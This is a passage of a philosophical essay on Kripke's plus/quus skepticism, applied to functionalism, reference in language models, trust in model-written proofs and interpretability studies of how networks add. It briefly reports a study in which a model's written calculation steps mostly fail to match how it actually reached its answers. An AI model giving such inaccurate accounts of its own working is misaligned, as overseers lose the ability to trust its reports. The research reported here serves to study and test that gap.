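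Even if content is normative for this reason, Boghossian thinks we can't use this against reductive accounts. The leading accounts already explain content through belief, in terms of when someone would accept a sentence or what they would infer from it. These accounts give us the best reason to think that belief comes before content, so we can't use that claim to refute them.

### What remains of the objection

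If there are only correctness conditions and instrumental oughts, Kripke's "should" adds little to the extensionality condition. Once a functionalist has explained what makes "125" true and "5" false, it follows that I should answer "125" if I want to speak truly.

The error problem also remains, but Glüer and Wikforss point out that it was never about obligation. It requires only that a theory leave room for mistakes. They also describe a problem that would survive a solution to it. Suppose a functionalist finds a suitable disposition, D, and proposes this principle:

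> Anyone who has D means addition by "+".

The skeptic can propose a rival:

> Anyone who has D means quaddition by "+".

Having D doesn't make the first principle correct and the second incorrect. The question of what would is close to the one behind the Privilege Argument, and it contains no "ought". Adding an "ought" wouldn't answer it, because the skeptic could propose rival principles for deriving what a person means from their obligations.

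Categorical oughts would not refute functionalism even if they existed. In *Obligations of Meaning*, Horwich (2022) accepts that meaning has normative consequences but thinks that a word's meaning consists in regularities in how people use it. These claims are compatible, just as killing is wrong but we can explain what killing is without mentioning wrongness. Likewise, it may be that anyone who means addition ought not to answer "5", even if no ought is part of what it is to mean addition. Horwich adds that what we mean by a sentence helps explain why we accept it, whereas the fact that we ought to use a word in a certain way doesn't explain why we do.

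Hannah Ginsborg builds a more modest norm into meaning. On Ginsborg's account, a speaker is disposed to use a word in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate, without first having a rule in mind. Taking the uses to be appropriate distinguishes a speaker from a parrot. It doesn't help with the redefined quus, because nobody has a sense of what is appropriate for numbers they can't grasp. Horwich suggests that taking a use to be appropriate may amount to neither correcting it nor showing dissatisfaction with it afterwards. If so, the unfeeling machine can take a use to be appropriate, since it crosses out "115" whenever its human counterpart would.

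Whiting's principle doesn't exclude the machine either, because it applies to anything for which "red" means red. One could exclude the machine by arguing that a thing without feelings can't have obligations and therefore means nothing. That argument relies on experience rather than on norms, as does the claim that only a conscious being can take a use to be appropriate.

### Can experience fix what a thought is about?

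Terence Horgan and George Graham, among others, defend the phenomenal intentionality view, which holds that conscious experience is the source of content. As Reiland explains it, your mind operates with the property of being a table, not the property of being a tabair, because you are conscious of the first property. The view has some intuitive support. A radio broadcast in a language you understand seems different from one in a language you don't, even if the sounds are equally clear. You can also hear "the chicken is ready to eat" as a remark about dinner and then as one about a hungry bird, and you seem to experience the change.

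Burgess gives another argument that meaning can depend on experience. Some people are born unable to feel pain. They could learn everything a functionalist says about pain, including that cuts cause it and that it makes people seek care, and use it to explain how others behave. Burgess argues that they still wouldn't know what the rest of us mean by "pain", because we learned the word while feeling it.

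Burgess extends this to belief with an example from before the American election of 2016. Bill Clinton might have said to himself with delight that Donald Trump would not be the next president, and the Republican governor Chris Christie might have said the same with disappointment. Burgess thinks their experiences would have shared something despite their different moods. A belief is called occurrent while someone is consciously thinking it. If occurrent beliefs have a felt character, a description of their causes and effects leaves something out.

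Most beliefs are not occurrent. The Clintons kept their beliefs about the election during dreamless sleep, when they felt nothing. But a sleeper's belief is, in part, a disposition to have the occurrent belief when awake, so Burgess argues that an account that fails for one fails for the other. The problem extends to other mental states because functionalism defines each one by its relations to the rest. Burgess grants that meaning has no feeling of its own, but people filling in a customs form in a language they don't know tend to feel puzzled and even distressed. Burgess concludes that a functionalist who can't account for distress can't account for meaning.

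The example of Clinton and Christie is weaker than it looks, because what they share may be the experience of saying certain English words to themselves. A Spanish speaker with the same belief would use other words. The argument from holism also has a gap, because a functionalist theory can mention feelings without defining them, as it already does with rain and umbrellas. It can then define belief and meaning by their links to feelings as well as to behaviour. A functionalist who takes this route gives up functionalism about pain but keeps it about content. As Burgess says, many functionalists now apply their view only to states without much felt character. The unfeeling machine would not fit such a theory exactly, but it might fit well enough if the theory requires only an approximate match.

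More importantly, even if Burgess is right, this doesn't help answer the skeptic. Someone who means the redefined quus by "+" would find the foreign form just as distressing as someone who means plus. Burgess may have shown that a functional description leaves something out, but not that the missing feelings determine which function a person means.

### Kripke's headache

Kripke thought that no feeling could determine what I mean by "plus". Suppose I have a special kind of headache whenever I think of the plus sign. Nothing about the headache shows whether I should answer "125" or "5" to "68 + 57". I might also picture two heaps of marbles coming together, but that image fits quounting as well as counting. Kripke also argued that when we look inward we don't find a special experience of meaning addition. People can add up a bill while thinking about the journey home.

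Reiland replies that these arguments depend on the demand for guidance, which applies to words but not to the contents of thought. An experience might therefore determine what a thought is about without helping the thinker decide anything. Reiland thinks the view should be judged by whether consciousness can ground content at all.

This answers Kripke's objection as he put it, but an experience would still have to meet the extensionality condition. If we describe the experience only by how it feels, we must explain why a person who meant the redefined quus couldn't feel the same. Describing it as the experience of thinking about *addition* rules out quus, but only because the description already includes the content. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can say that the feeling and the content are inseparable, which is consistent but assumes the fact that the skeptic asked them to explain.

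It is also hard to say how the experience of meaning plus would differ from that of meaning the redefined quus. A person who had decided to mean quus might now and then think "unless the numbers are enormous", but that thought would have causes and effects, so a functionalist could cite it too. Without a thought like that, a person who meant quus and a person who meant plus would seem to have the same experience when they work out 68 + 57.

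If phenomenal intentionality is nevertheless true, the machine doesn't mean addition. On a strict version of the view, its states have no content of their own, and "125" is a true answer only as we read it. On a milder version, functional roles give its states some content, but without experience nothing makes that content plus rather than one of its rivals. The human counterpart, with the same organisation and answers, would mean plus.

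### Taking meaning as basic

Primitivism is the view that facts about meaning are basic, so meaning addition by "plus" doesn't consist in a disposition, a feeling or anything else. Kripke discussed it only briefly and called it desperate, because it leaves the nature of the primitive state "completely mysterious" and doesn't explain how I can be confident that I am in it now. He also could not see how a finite state of mind could rule out every quus-like interpretation.

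The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies to the skeptic. Colin McGinn argues that the skeptic assumes facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind, a premise Kripke neither states nor defends. McGinn also notes that Kripke is content to leave meaning unreduced in his other work. Boghossian adds that Kripke would have to show that basic facts about meaning are objectionably strange, not just call them mysterious, and he didn't. But Boghossian finds primitivism, the view that such facts are basic, believable only for the contents of thoughts and implausible for the meanings of words.

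McGinn is right about the missing premise, which is also the first premise of the three-line version of the skeptic's argument. Treating something as basic isn't always mysterious. Physicists don't explain what electric charge consists in, but charge appears in laws that explain a great deal. According to Reiland, Tyler Burge similarly regards representation as a basic notion of psychology, and thinks that our minds operate with ordinary properties like *being a body*, instead of bent ones like quaddition, because evolution selected them to do so. That explanation is more plausible for perceiving bodies than for adding.

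Kripke's worry about interpretation is harder to dismiss. John McDowell replies that understanding a word isn't like having a sign in the mind that still needs interpreting, so there is nothing for the skeptic to reinterpret. But Boghossian later found a regress that also affects primitivists. To act on a general rule, a person seems to have to infer what it requires in the present case, but inferring is itself a way of following a rule. Alexander Miller answers that someone with the right training applies the rule directly, without inferring anything further. That stops the regress but doesn't explain how the rule guides the person.

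A functionalist can accept primitivism about content and still hold that a state's role makes it a belief, giving up only the reductive account of what the belief is about. The unfeeling machine would then have states that work like beliefs, and whether those states had content would depend on how the basic facts about content relate to other facts.

Primitivists disagree about that relation. Some think that facts about meaning are irreducible but can't vary unless other facts vary too. If meaning depends only on functional organisation, the machine means addition, but if it also depends on experience, the machine may not. Boghossian argues from the finitude problem that determinate meanings can't depend on other facts even in this loose way, because all those facts together fit more than one function. On that view, someone who knew everything about how the machine worked and what, if anything,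 it felt couldn't tell from this whether it meant addition. The same would be true of another person, because two people could be alike in every other respect and mean different things by "plus".

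## Can a community supply the meaning, and does that reach language models?

Most of the candidates so far have been facts about a single person, such as their answers, brain, history or experience. Kripke's skeptical solution replaces the search for such a fact with an appeal to the speaker's community.

### The skeptical solution

Kripke modelled this solution on Hume, who found no necessary connection between cause and effect and explained our talk of causes by our habits. Under this solution, we concede that no fact about Jones makes it true that he means addition by "plus". We then explain the sentence "Jones means addition" by when we are entitled to assert it and why asserting it is useful, rather than by what would make it true.

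According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with the community's often enough, especially for simple sums, and if the wrong ones aren't bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 is bizarre, while answering 115 is an ordinary slip by someone who seems to be using the same procedure as the rest of us. Saying what people mean in this way is useful because we depend on each other's arithmetic, for example when we buy five apples and need the grocer to count as we do.

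Appealing to a community handles Smith, who always forgets to carry, better than Warren's theory did. Her answer of 28 to 19 + 19 comes from a recognisable version of the usual procedure, so her neighbours can say that she means addition and has made a mistake. If we don't compare Smith with anyone else, we can say only that 28 seems right to her. Kripke took this to be Wittgenstein's reason for denying that anyone can follow a rule privately.

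Kripke rejected one way of extending the solution, the theory that an answer is correct because the community is disposed to give it. This theory has the same problems as dispositionalism about individuals. Nobody in the community can add two inaccessible numbers, so the community's dispositions fit the redefined quus as well as they fit plus. Communities also make mistakes. Everyone in a village might call the same cow a "horse" on a dark night, and the theory would wrongly count them all as right.

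Kripke avoids these problems by not saying what makes an answer correct, but he then owes an account of what we are doing when we say that Jones means addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers two:

- **Error theory:** all such statements are false, but making them is useful. We would still need a rule for when to make them, and an error theorist denies that anyone follows one rule and not another.
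- **Non-factualism:** such statements don't try to state facts, just as "Let's write a fugue!" doesn't. But this sentence still has conditions of correct use. Suppose Glenn may say it only if he plans to write a fugue. The skeptic can suggest that, after some future date, he may say it only if he plans to write a novel. The non-factualist needs a fact about Glenn or his community that rules this out.

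George Wilson thinks Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts facts about meaning but holds that what we mean by a word is settled only over time. Alexander Miller objects that the original skeptical argument works against this view too.

The skeptical solution describes well how we decide what other people mean. But it doesn't give functionalists the determinate content they need, because the skeptic can ask the same questions about "agree with the community" that they asked about "plus".

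### Could a machine take part?

A machine could satisfy every part of Kripke's test, which concerns answers, procedures and other people's trust. A pocket calculator gives the same sums as we do, but if it goes wrong, we repair it or throw it away. A language model is more like a participant, since people tell it when it has made a mistake, it revises its answer, and they rely on the result.

It is harder for a model to agree with us in procedure than in answers. *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) describes early models that could explain clearly how to invert a three-by-three matrix but made many errors when they tried it. We would hesitate to say that a person who did this had mastered the method. Tanswell and Berg add that newer models do much better. If a model's answers, working and responses to correction all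 match ours, the skeptical solution gives us no reason to treat it differently from Jones.

A shared form of life, including similar bodies and upbringings, seems to matter to Kripke's test only because it explains why people agree. Training might produce the same agreement in another way, so a language model might not need that shared life to belong to the community. The limitation is that, on the skeptical solution, when we count a machine as a participant, we aren't stating any fact about what it means, only that we are entitled to treat it as one of us.

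### Names that travel

A community can also contribute to meaning through the history of its words. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because of a chain of speakers that leads back to an initial "baptism", when somebody gave that person the name. Later speakers can use the name without knowing anything about the person it names.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything about anyone. Luke differs from the ants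 because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

Suppose a language model trains on the same sentence and then produces it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history of the words can determine what they refer to, even if the user knows nothing about that history. This is their reply to the objection that the model has only received strings of symbols, which don't determine their own reference. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most of us would accept that Izzy could refer to Peano.

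Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a model belongs to our speech community. They take its ordinary-looking conversation as evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history doesn't in general ground its reference. The argument draws on work about contrastive explanation, which concerns why one thing is the case rather than another. For example, the fact that Earth's rivers contain H2O and not XYZ may explain why "water" refers to H2O *rather than* XYZ, but it doesn't follow that this fact explains why the word refers to anything. If something else is needed, the obvious candidate is an intention.

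### Can design replace an intention?

Kripke held that a speaker continues a name's causal chain only if they intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, your use of the name has a causal history that goes back to the emperor, but you are talking about the aardvark.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that the names they use can refer anyway. On Koch's account, people are free to start using a name differently, so they need an intention to keep to the old use. That intention makes later uses of the name continuous with earlier ones. Developers build a language model to use words as its training texts do, and the model can't decide to use a name for something else, so its design provides this continuity without an intention.

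Green objects in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that models don't use words in just the same way as people. Models represent words as lists of numbers based on statistics, and a model without perception can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the argument requires continuity of use, not similar psychology, and that people can refer by name to things they can't identify by sight. Koch's answer is convincing, since Luke couldn't pick out Peano either.

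Green proposes a simpler route that would cover all words, not just names and words for kinds of thing. It relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a "phatic act", which is uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. You can do this without understanding the words. If you say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and then a verb, your words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the shape of that sentence would contain no words. Green argues that language models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, so their words have their usual meanings.

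Koch replies that phatic acts need intentions too. If a competent speaker's cough sounds exactly like "go", the speaker hasn't uttered the word, because they didn't intend to. Green and Koch both work on the assumption that models lack intentions, which would mean that models can't perform phatic acts.

Koch's reply is awkward for Koch's own view, though. If a model's design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, it is hard to see why the design couldn't also replace the intention to speak English. A model produces "go" because its developers trained it on English, whereas a cough that sounds like "go" is an accident. Unless Koch has a reason to let design replace one intention but not the other, the two accounts succeed or fail together.

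### Words without a thinker

Jumbly Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that we should use theories of linguistic content, on which speakers draw on a language that already exists, to judge whether a model's sentences mean anything. On Grindrod's view, we have wrongly been using theories of mental content, which are meant to explain what makes an internal state about something.

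One such theory, Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, distinguishes a name's producers, who have dealings with its bearer and add to what the community knows, from its consumers, who rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They can use names meaningfully, but only because people have kept those names connected to things. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, but Grindrod considers a version without this requirement.

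The other theory Grindrod uses is Millikan's, on which words have lineages, much as hearts do. People go on reproducing a word because it has benefited both speakers and hearers, and a new use belongs to the lineage if this function helps to explain why the use occurred. The function does not help to explain the ants' trail, but Grindrod argues that it helps to explain a language model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to choose each word. A simple program that predicts each word from the one before it would be sensitive to very few of these factors.

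Both theories have trouble with ambiguity. A sign like "bank" belongs to two lineages, and the usual way to say which one a speaker is using is to appeal to the speaker's intentions. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can help settle what a word referred to, but leaves much of the problem for further work.

### The case for meaninglessness

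Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start with a speaker, Sita, who mistakes a cricket bat in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to mean one. Yet most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so "bat" seems to have the meaning she intended. They think the point applies to all words, because any string of letters could have endlessly many meanings, and a speaker has to connect it with one particular set of conventions.

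The intentions they require are modest. A child can have them without any concept of meaning or convention. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of equipment, and it is enough that the first leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing like this, for several reasons:

- It divides text into fragments that often don't match words or other units of meaning.
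- It encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- It learns only to predict fragments, and the same type of network could train on brain scans or proteins without registering the difference.

On their view, the outputs have only an "ersatz meaning", which readers give them by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

The second reason is true only of the first stage of processing. As Grindrod explains, the network then adjusts each word's numbers according to the surrounding words, so "bat" in a passage about cricket gets different numbers from "bat" in a passage about caves. These differences affect what the model writes next. A model could therefore have two states that both lead to the word "bat", as Sita does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that neither state is *about* anything, but ambiguity doesn't show this, so they would need a separate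 argument about the content of internal states.

They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, training on them would produce the same network and outputs. They use this example to argue against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who say that a model's outputs have derived meaning, somewhat as a photocopy does, partly because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

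The example shows that a model's weights don't determine what its words mean, so someone who defends their meaning has to rely on something outside the network. Someone who thinks history determines reference expects this result, because people on Earth and Twin Earth can be alike inside and still refer to different liquids. But the example doesn't show that the outputs are meaningless. A photocopier would also produce the same marks from a book in English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning.

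### What the chains don't settle

A chain can pass on only the meaning that was there at the beginning. Koch assumes that the names in the training data already refer, which is reasonable in a debate about machines, but the skeptic asks what made them refer. A baptism doesn't settle this, because someone who pointed at a tree and said "elm" also pointed at something that was either an elm or a chair at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. It is even less clear how anyone could have baptised addition, since nobody can point at it.

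Deferring to experts has the same limitation. It helps with the original quus, since a child who has never added numbers above 57 can mean addition because the adults who taught them have added larger ones. A language model could benefit in the same way. But no expert has added two inaccessible numbers. If nothing makes mathematicians mean plus rather than the redefined quus, then the meaning is also indeterminate for the children and models that defer to them.

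A meaningful sentence also doesn't show that whoever produced it has a belief. You can use a language you don't know to say, truly, that a dog barks, and in the Chinese Room, Searle hands out sentences that his readers understand but he doesn't. Grindrod's theories give meaning to a model's words without attributing thoughts to the model. This makes it easier to defend the conclusion that the words have meaning, but it doesn't answer the functionalist's question about thoughts.

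### Deviant concepts in proofs

If we can't tell from finitely many answers which function someone means, perhaps we shouldn't trust a language model's proofs. Tanswell and Berg defend a version of this claim. They set aside what the model means and assume that it follows no rules. They worry that the finitely many examples it learned from fit deviant patterns as well as the intended one. However reliable the model has been, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it would give 5.

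They conclude that such proofs can't provide *mathematical* justification, which requires more than reliability. They compare the proofs to the Miller–Rabin test. This test can show that a large number is prime with as little chance of error as we like, but mathematicians don't regard a positive result as a proof.

The same worry seems to apply to human mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience has shown deviant concepts to be rare among them and easy to correct, whereas models respond in arbitrary ways. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it fits badly with their claim that no improvement in reliability would help. If experience can justify our trust in people, enough of it could also justify trusting a model.

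Tanswell and Berg don't think having a person check the proof is enough either. They borrow the term "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow for an arrangement where the machine does the thinking and a person watches for errors. People are bad at constant vigilance, and errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. A model can also make mistakes where no competent mathematician would, in prose that sounds authoritative.

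A computer could instead check every step of the proof if it were written in a formal language such as Lean. Tanswell and Berg respond that a model would first have to translate the informal proof into Lean. The model might add an assumption or make the theorem trivial, so a verdict of "valid" would show only that the theorem is probably true.

This response doesn't cover every case. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who argues that a model's unreliability doesn't matter if people first state the theorem formally and the model then supplies a formal proof. There is then no informal proof to translate. If the model used a deviant concept of addition on some line, as in Tanswell and Berg's example, the proof-checking software would reject that step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they meant and that the proof uses no extra assumptions,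 but they can do this without reading every line.

Even when a model translates an informal proof, the translation doesn't have to be faithful. If the theorem is stated correctly and every step passes the proof checker, the theorem is true, whether or not the steps match the original. Tanswell and Berg mention the classification of finite simple groups, a proof so long that the mathematicians involved expected it to contain fixable errors. If a model repaired such an error while translating the proof into Lean, the translation would be unfaithful to the original but a better proof.

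Tanswell and Berg are right that a proof can be too long for anyone to take in, and that a proof should ideally help us understand why a theorem is true. But their complaint is about length, and it also applied to the 1977 computer-assisted proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which most mathematicians came to accept. The skeptic can still ask what makes Lean's software apply the ordinary rules of logic and not rules that differ in proofs too long for any computer to check. The same question arises for human referees, so it gives no reason to trust a model's proof less than a person's.

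## Do neural networks that add follow the rule for addition?

Researchers who suspect that a neural network has a deviant concept of addition can do more than check its answers. If the network is open, they can read every weight, switch off any part and run the same sum again, which nobody can do with a mathematician's brain. If the way a system works makes it an adder and not a quadder, these networks are a good place to look for the fact that the skeptic says is missing.

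### Stating a rule and using it

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to testing language models. They argue that a high score on a finite set of sums can't show that a model has learned the rule, so testers should also ask whether it can form a rule and keep applying it to new cases. They tried this with ten open models of up to 70 billion weights, all well behind today's strongest models. They gave the models no calculator and turned off the "thinking" mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering.

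One test used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as a formula, here (a − b − c) × d. It then had to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 percent of the second problems when asked directly and 86.9 percent using its formula. The smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 percent directly but only 72.0 percent using its formula.

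Qwen3-32B found a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems and then solved 181 of those, or 95 percent, so finding the formula was the harder part. With numbers of up to 13 digits, it solved only 90 of the 191. But its overall score with formulas at that scale was still higher than when it answered directly, 43.5 percent against 36.4 percent, so the trouble was probably the long arithmetic rather than the use of a formula.

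In another test, the researchers gave the models a rule for adding column by column and asked them to write down every step. At each step, the rule removes the last digit of both numbers, adds these digits to the carry, and puts the new digit at the front of the answer. For 68 + 57 it works like this:

| Step | Left of 68 | Left of 57 | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 68 | 57 | 0 | |
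| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

Nothing remains to add, so the last carry goes in front and the answer is 125.

Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits, and 39 of 100 when they had 35. It carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, for example, it put a 0 in front of the answer at every step. Its recorded steps led to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Over all lengths up to 50 digits, it got 594 sums right, but only 28 of those answers matched the result of its recorded steps. About half of its recorded carries were right, which is what it would have scored by writing the same carry every time.

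Something other than the written steps must have produced most of the correct answers. So we can't tell which procedure a model follows by reading the steps it writes down.

### Do failures on long sums point to quus?

Barman and colleagues also trained several smaller models to add, and say that performance collapses on longer numbers "as the plus/quus problem predicts." But Kripke's puzzle doesn't predict this, because someone who means plus may still make mistakes in a long sum, and the redefined quus differs from plus only on sums that no one can do.

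Much of Qwen3-32B's decline doesn't need a special explanation either. If it got each column right 97.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get 90 percent of five-digit sums right and 48 percent of 35-digit sums. It got 39 percent of the 35-digit sums right, which is not far off. A person who slipped in one column out of fifty would show a similar decline, and we wouldn't conclude that they meant something other than addition. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell faster, from 82 percent to 0, while the same calculation predicts a fall to about 25 percent.

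The smaller models failed more abruptly. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76 percent of sums right within that range and none right with 21 or 22 digits. Slips at a steady rate couldn't cause such a sudden drop. But when the researchers gave the model extra information about which column each digit belonged to, it got 73 percent right with 21 or 22 digits and 34 percent with 23 or 24. That information included nothing about how to add or carry, so part of the model's difficulty was lining up the columns. The model is more like the hardware adder that has no ninth cell than like a machine built to quadd.

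Better results would not answer the skeptic. A language model that can run code could use an ordinary program to do a 35-digit sum, and a stronger model may be able to do it unaided, but the redefined quus would fit those answers too. To make progress, we have to ask how a network gets its answers.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113, much as the eight-bit adder adds modulo 256, and worked out the method it had learned. The network was a transformer, the type used in language models, but with only one layer.

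By coincidence, this task resembles Kripke's example. If both numbers are below 57, their sum is at most 112, so addition modulo 113 gives the same answer as ordinary addition. For 68 + 57, it gives 12 instead of 125. We couldn't tell from the network's answers to the smaller sums which of the two functions it computes, but we can tell from its weights.

The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the general method formed gradually before the improvement appeared, and the network then lost the parts that stored memorised answers.

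The method treats numbers as positions on a circle. The network uses five circles, and on each of them the number n lies k × n / 113 of the way round, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. On the circle for 14, it adds 68 and 57 as follows:

1. The position of 68 is 952/113, which is eight full turns and 48/113 of a turn. The position of 57 is 798/113, which is seven full turns and 7/113.
2. Together, the two part-turns make 55/113 of a turn.
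3. The position of 12 is 168/113, which is one full turn and 55/113. So 12 matches the sum exactly.

The network represents each position by its sine and cosine, and adds the positions using identities from school trigonometry such as this one:

> cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. A perfect match scores 1 and a point on the opposite side scores −1. One circle is not enough, because 4 is only 1/113 of a turn away from 12 on the circle for 14. The other circles separate them. Here are the scores for 12, for 4, and for 5, the answer that quus would give, if every circle counts equally:

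| Circle | Score for 12 | Score for 4 | Score for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.67 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.49 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | −0.97 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.80 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | 0.18 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | −0.43 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

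This bears on Kripke's argument that we can't tell a machine's program from its malfunctions unless we already know what it is supposed to compute. The five frequencies stand out in the weights whichever answers we consider correct, which gives us a reason to treat the remaining activity as noise. The researchers knew the intended function and used it to measure the improvement, but someone who didn't know it could have noticed the same pattern.

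### The clock and the pizza

Other networks give the same answers by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some added angles, as Nanda and colleagues had found, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others computed the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which usually lies inside the circle. The midpoints for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from which slice of the circle, like a slice of pizza, contains the midpoint.

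The Pizza method works less well when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because the halfway point is then at the centre, where all the slices meet. A Pizza network's score for the correct answer therefore depends much more on how far apart the two numbers are than a Clock network's does. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell which method a network had learned.

So two systems can give the same answers but reach them differently, and we can find out which method each one uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both methods as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders when we divide it by several others.

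### Addition in a language model

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods are less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four such models. Its main example is Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol instead of a string of digits. When the model works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of particular answers, and together they give 158 the highest score.

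The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to simple patterns like these. Switching off neurons whose patterns applied to a problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns did not. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

A hardware adder also consists of parts that each respond to a simple pattern, and no single part of it adds, so being built this way doesn't show that the model isn't really adding or subtracting. The more important difference is that the model's parts don't always work properly. Nikankin and colleagues found that wrong answers came mainly from neurons giving the correct answer too little support, not from a shortage of relevant neurons. They acknowledge that they looked for patterns that people would recognise, so the model may divide the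 task in ways they missed.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found more order in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. August is the eighth month, and the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied part of the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction tended to make it answer 14.

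In one layer, 28 neurons do most of this adding. When the researchers switched them off, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 percent. Accuracy was still 86 percent when they instead switched off the layer's other neurons of the same kind. The 28 neurons form groups that each track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 20 are 0, 2, 2 and 2, which fit 22 but not 21 or 23.

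These results and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 2 follows a simple pattern, and it could also belong to the group for 10.

Feucht and colleagues also found a way to locate some of the model's mistakes. For example, the model gives the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October. When they copied its internal state from questions like this into an ordinary sum, the model produced the correct total (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63 percent of attempts. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month. Psychologists would need this kind of evidence about Smith, who forgets to carry.

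By themselves, though, the six remainders the researchers found determine a sum only up to a multiple of 100, so they are the same for 14 and 114. When the researchers copied the state for 6 + 8, the model did sometimes answer 114. They suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds when processing months, and they think they may have missed neurons that track larger periods.

### How many explanations fit one network?

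Even when a network is small enough to examine completely, more than one account of how it works may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every way of cutting the network down and found 85 smaller circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 accounts of which logical operations its neurons performed. This count excludes accounts that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

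A circuit that can do a task by itself may not be what the whole network relies on. But Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate algorithms by altering activity inside the intact network, and both matched it perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Choosing the simplest account still left more than one. Many more accounts fit larger networks, while fewer fit networks trained on several tasks at once, so spare capacity is probably part of the reason so many accounts fit.

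Researchers have found similar problems in language models, though not in studies of arithmetic:

- Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models doing a simple copying task. The circuits had different connections but appeared to perform the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance.
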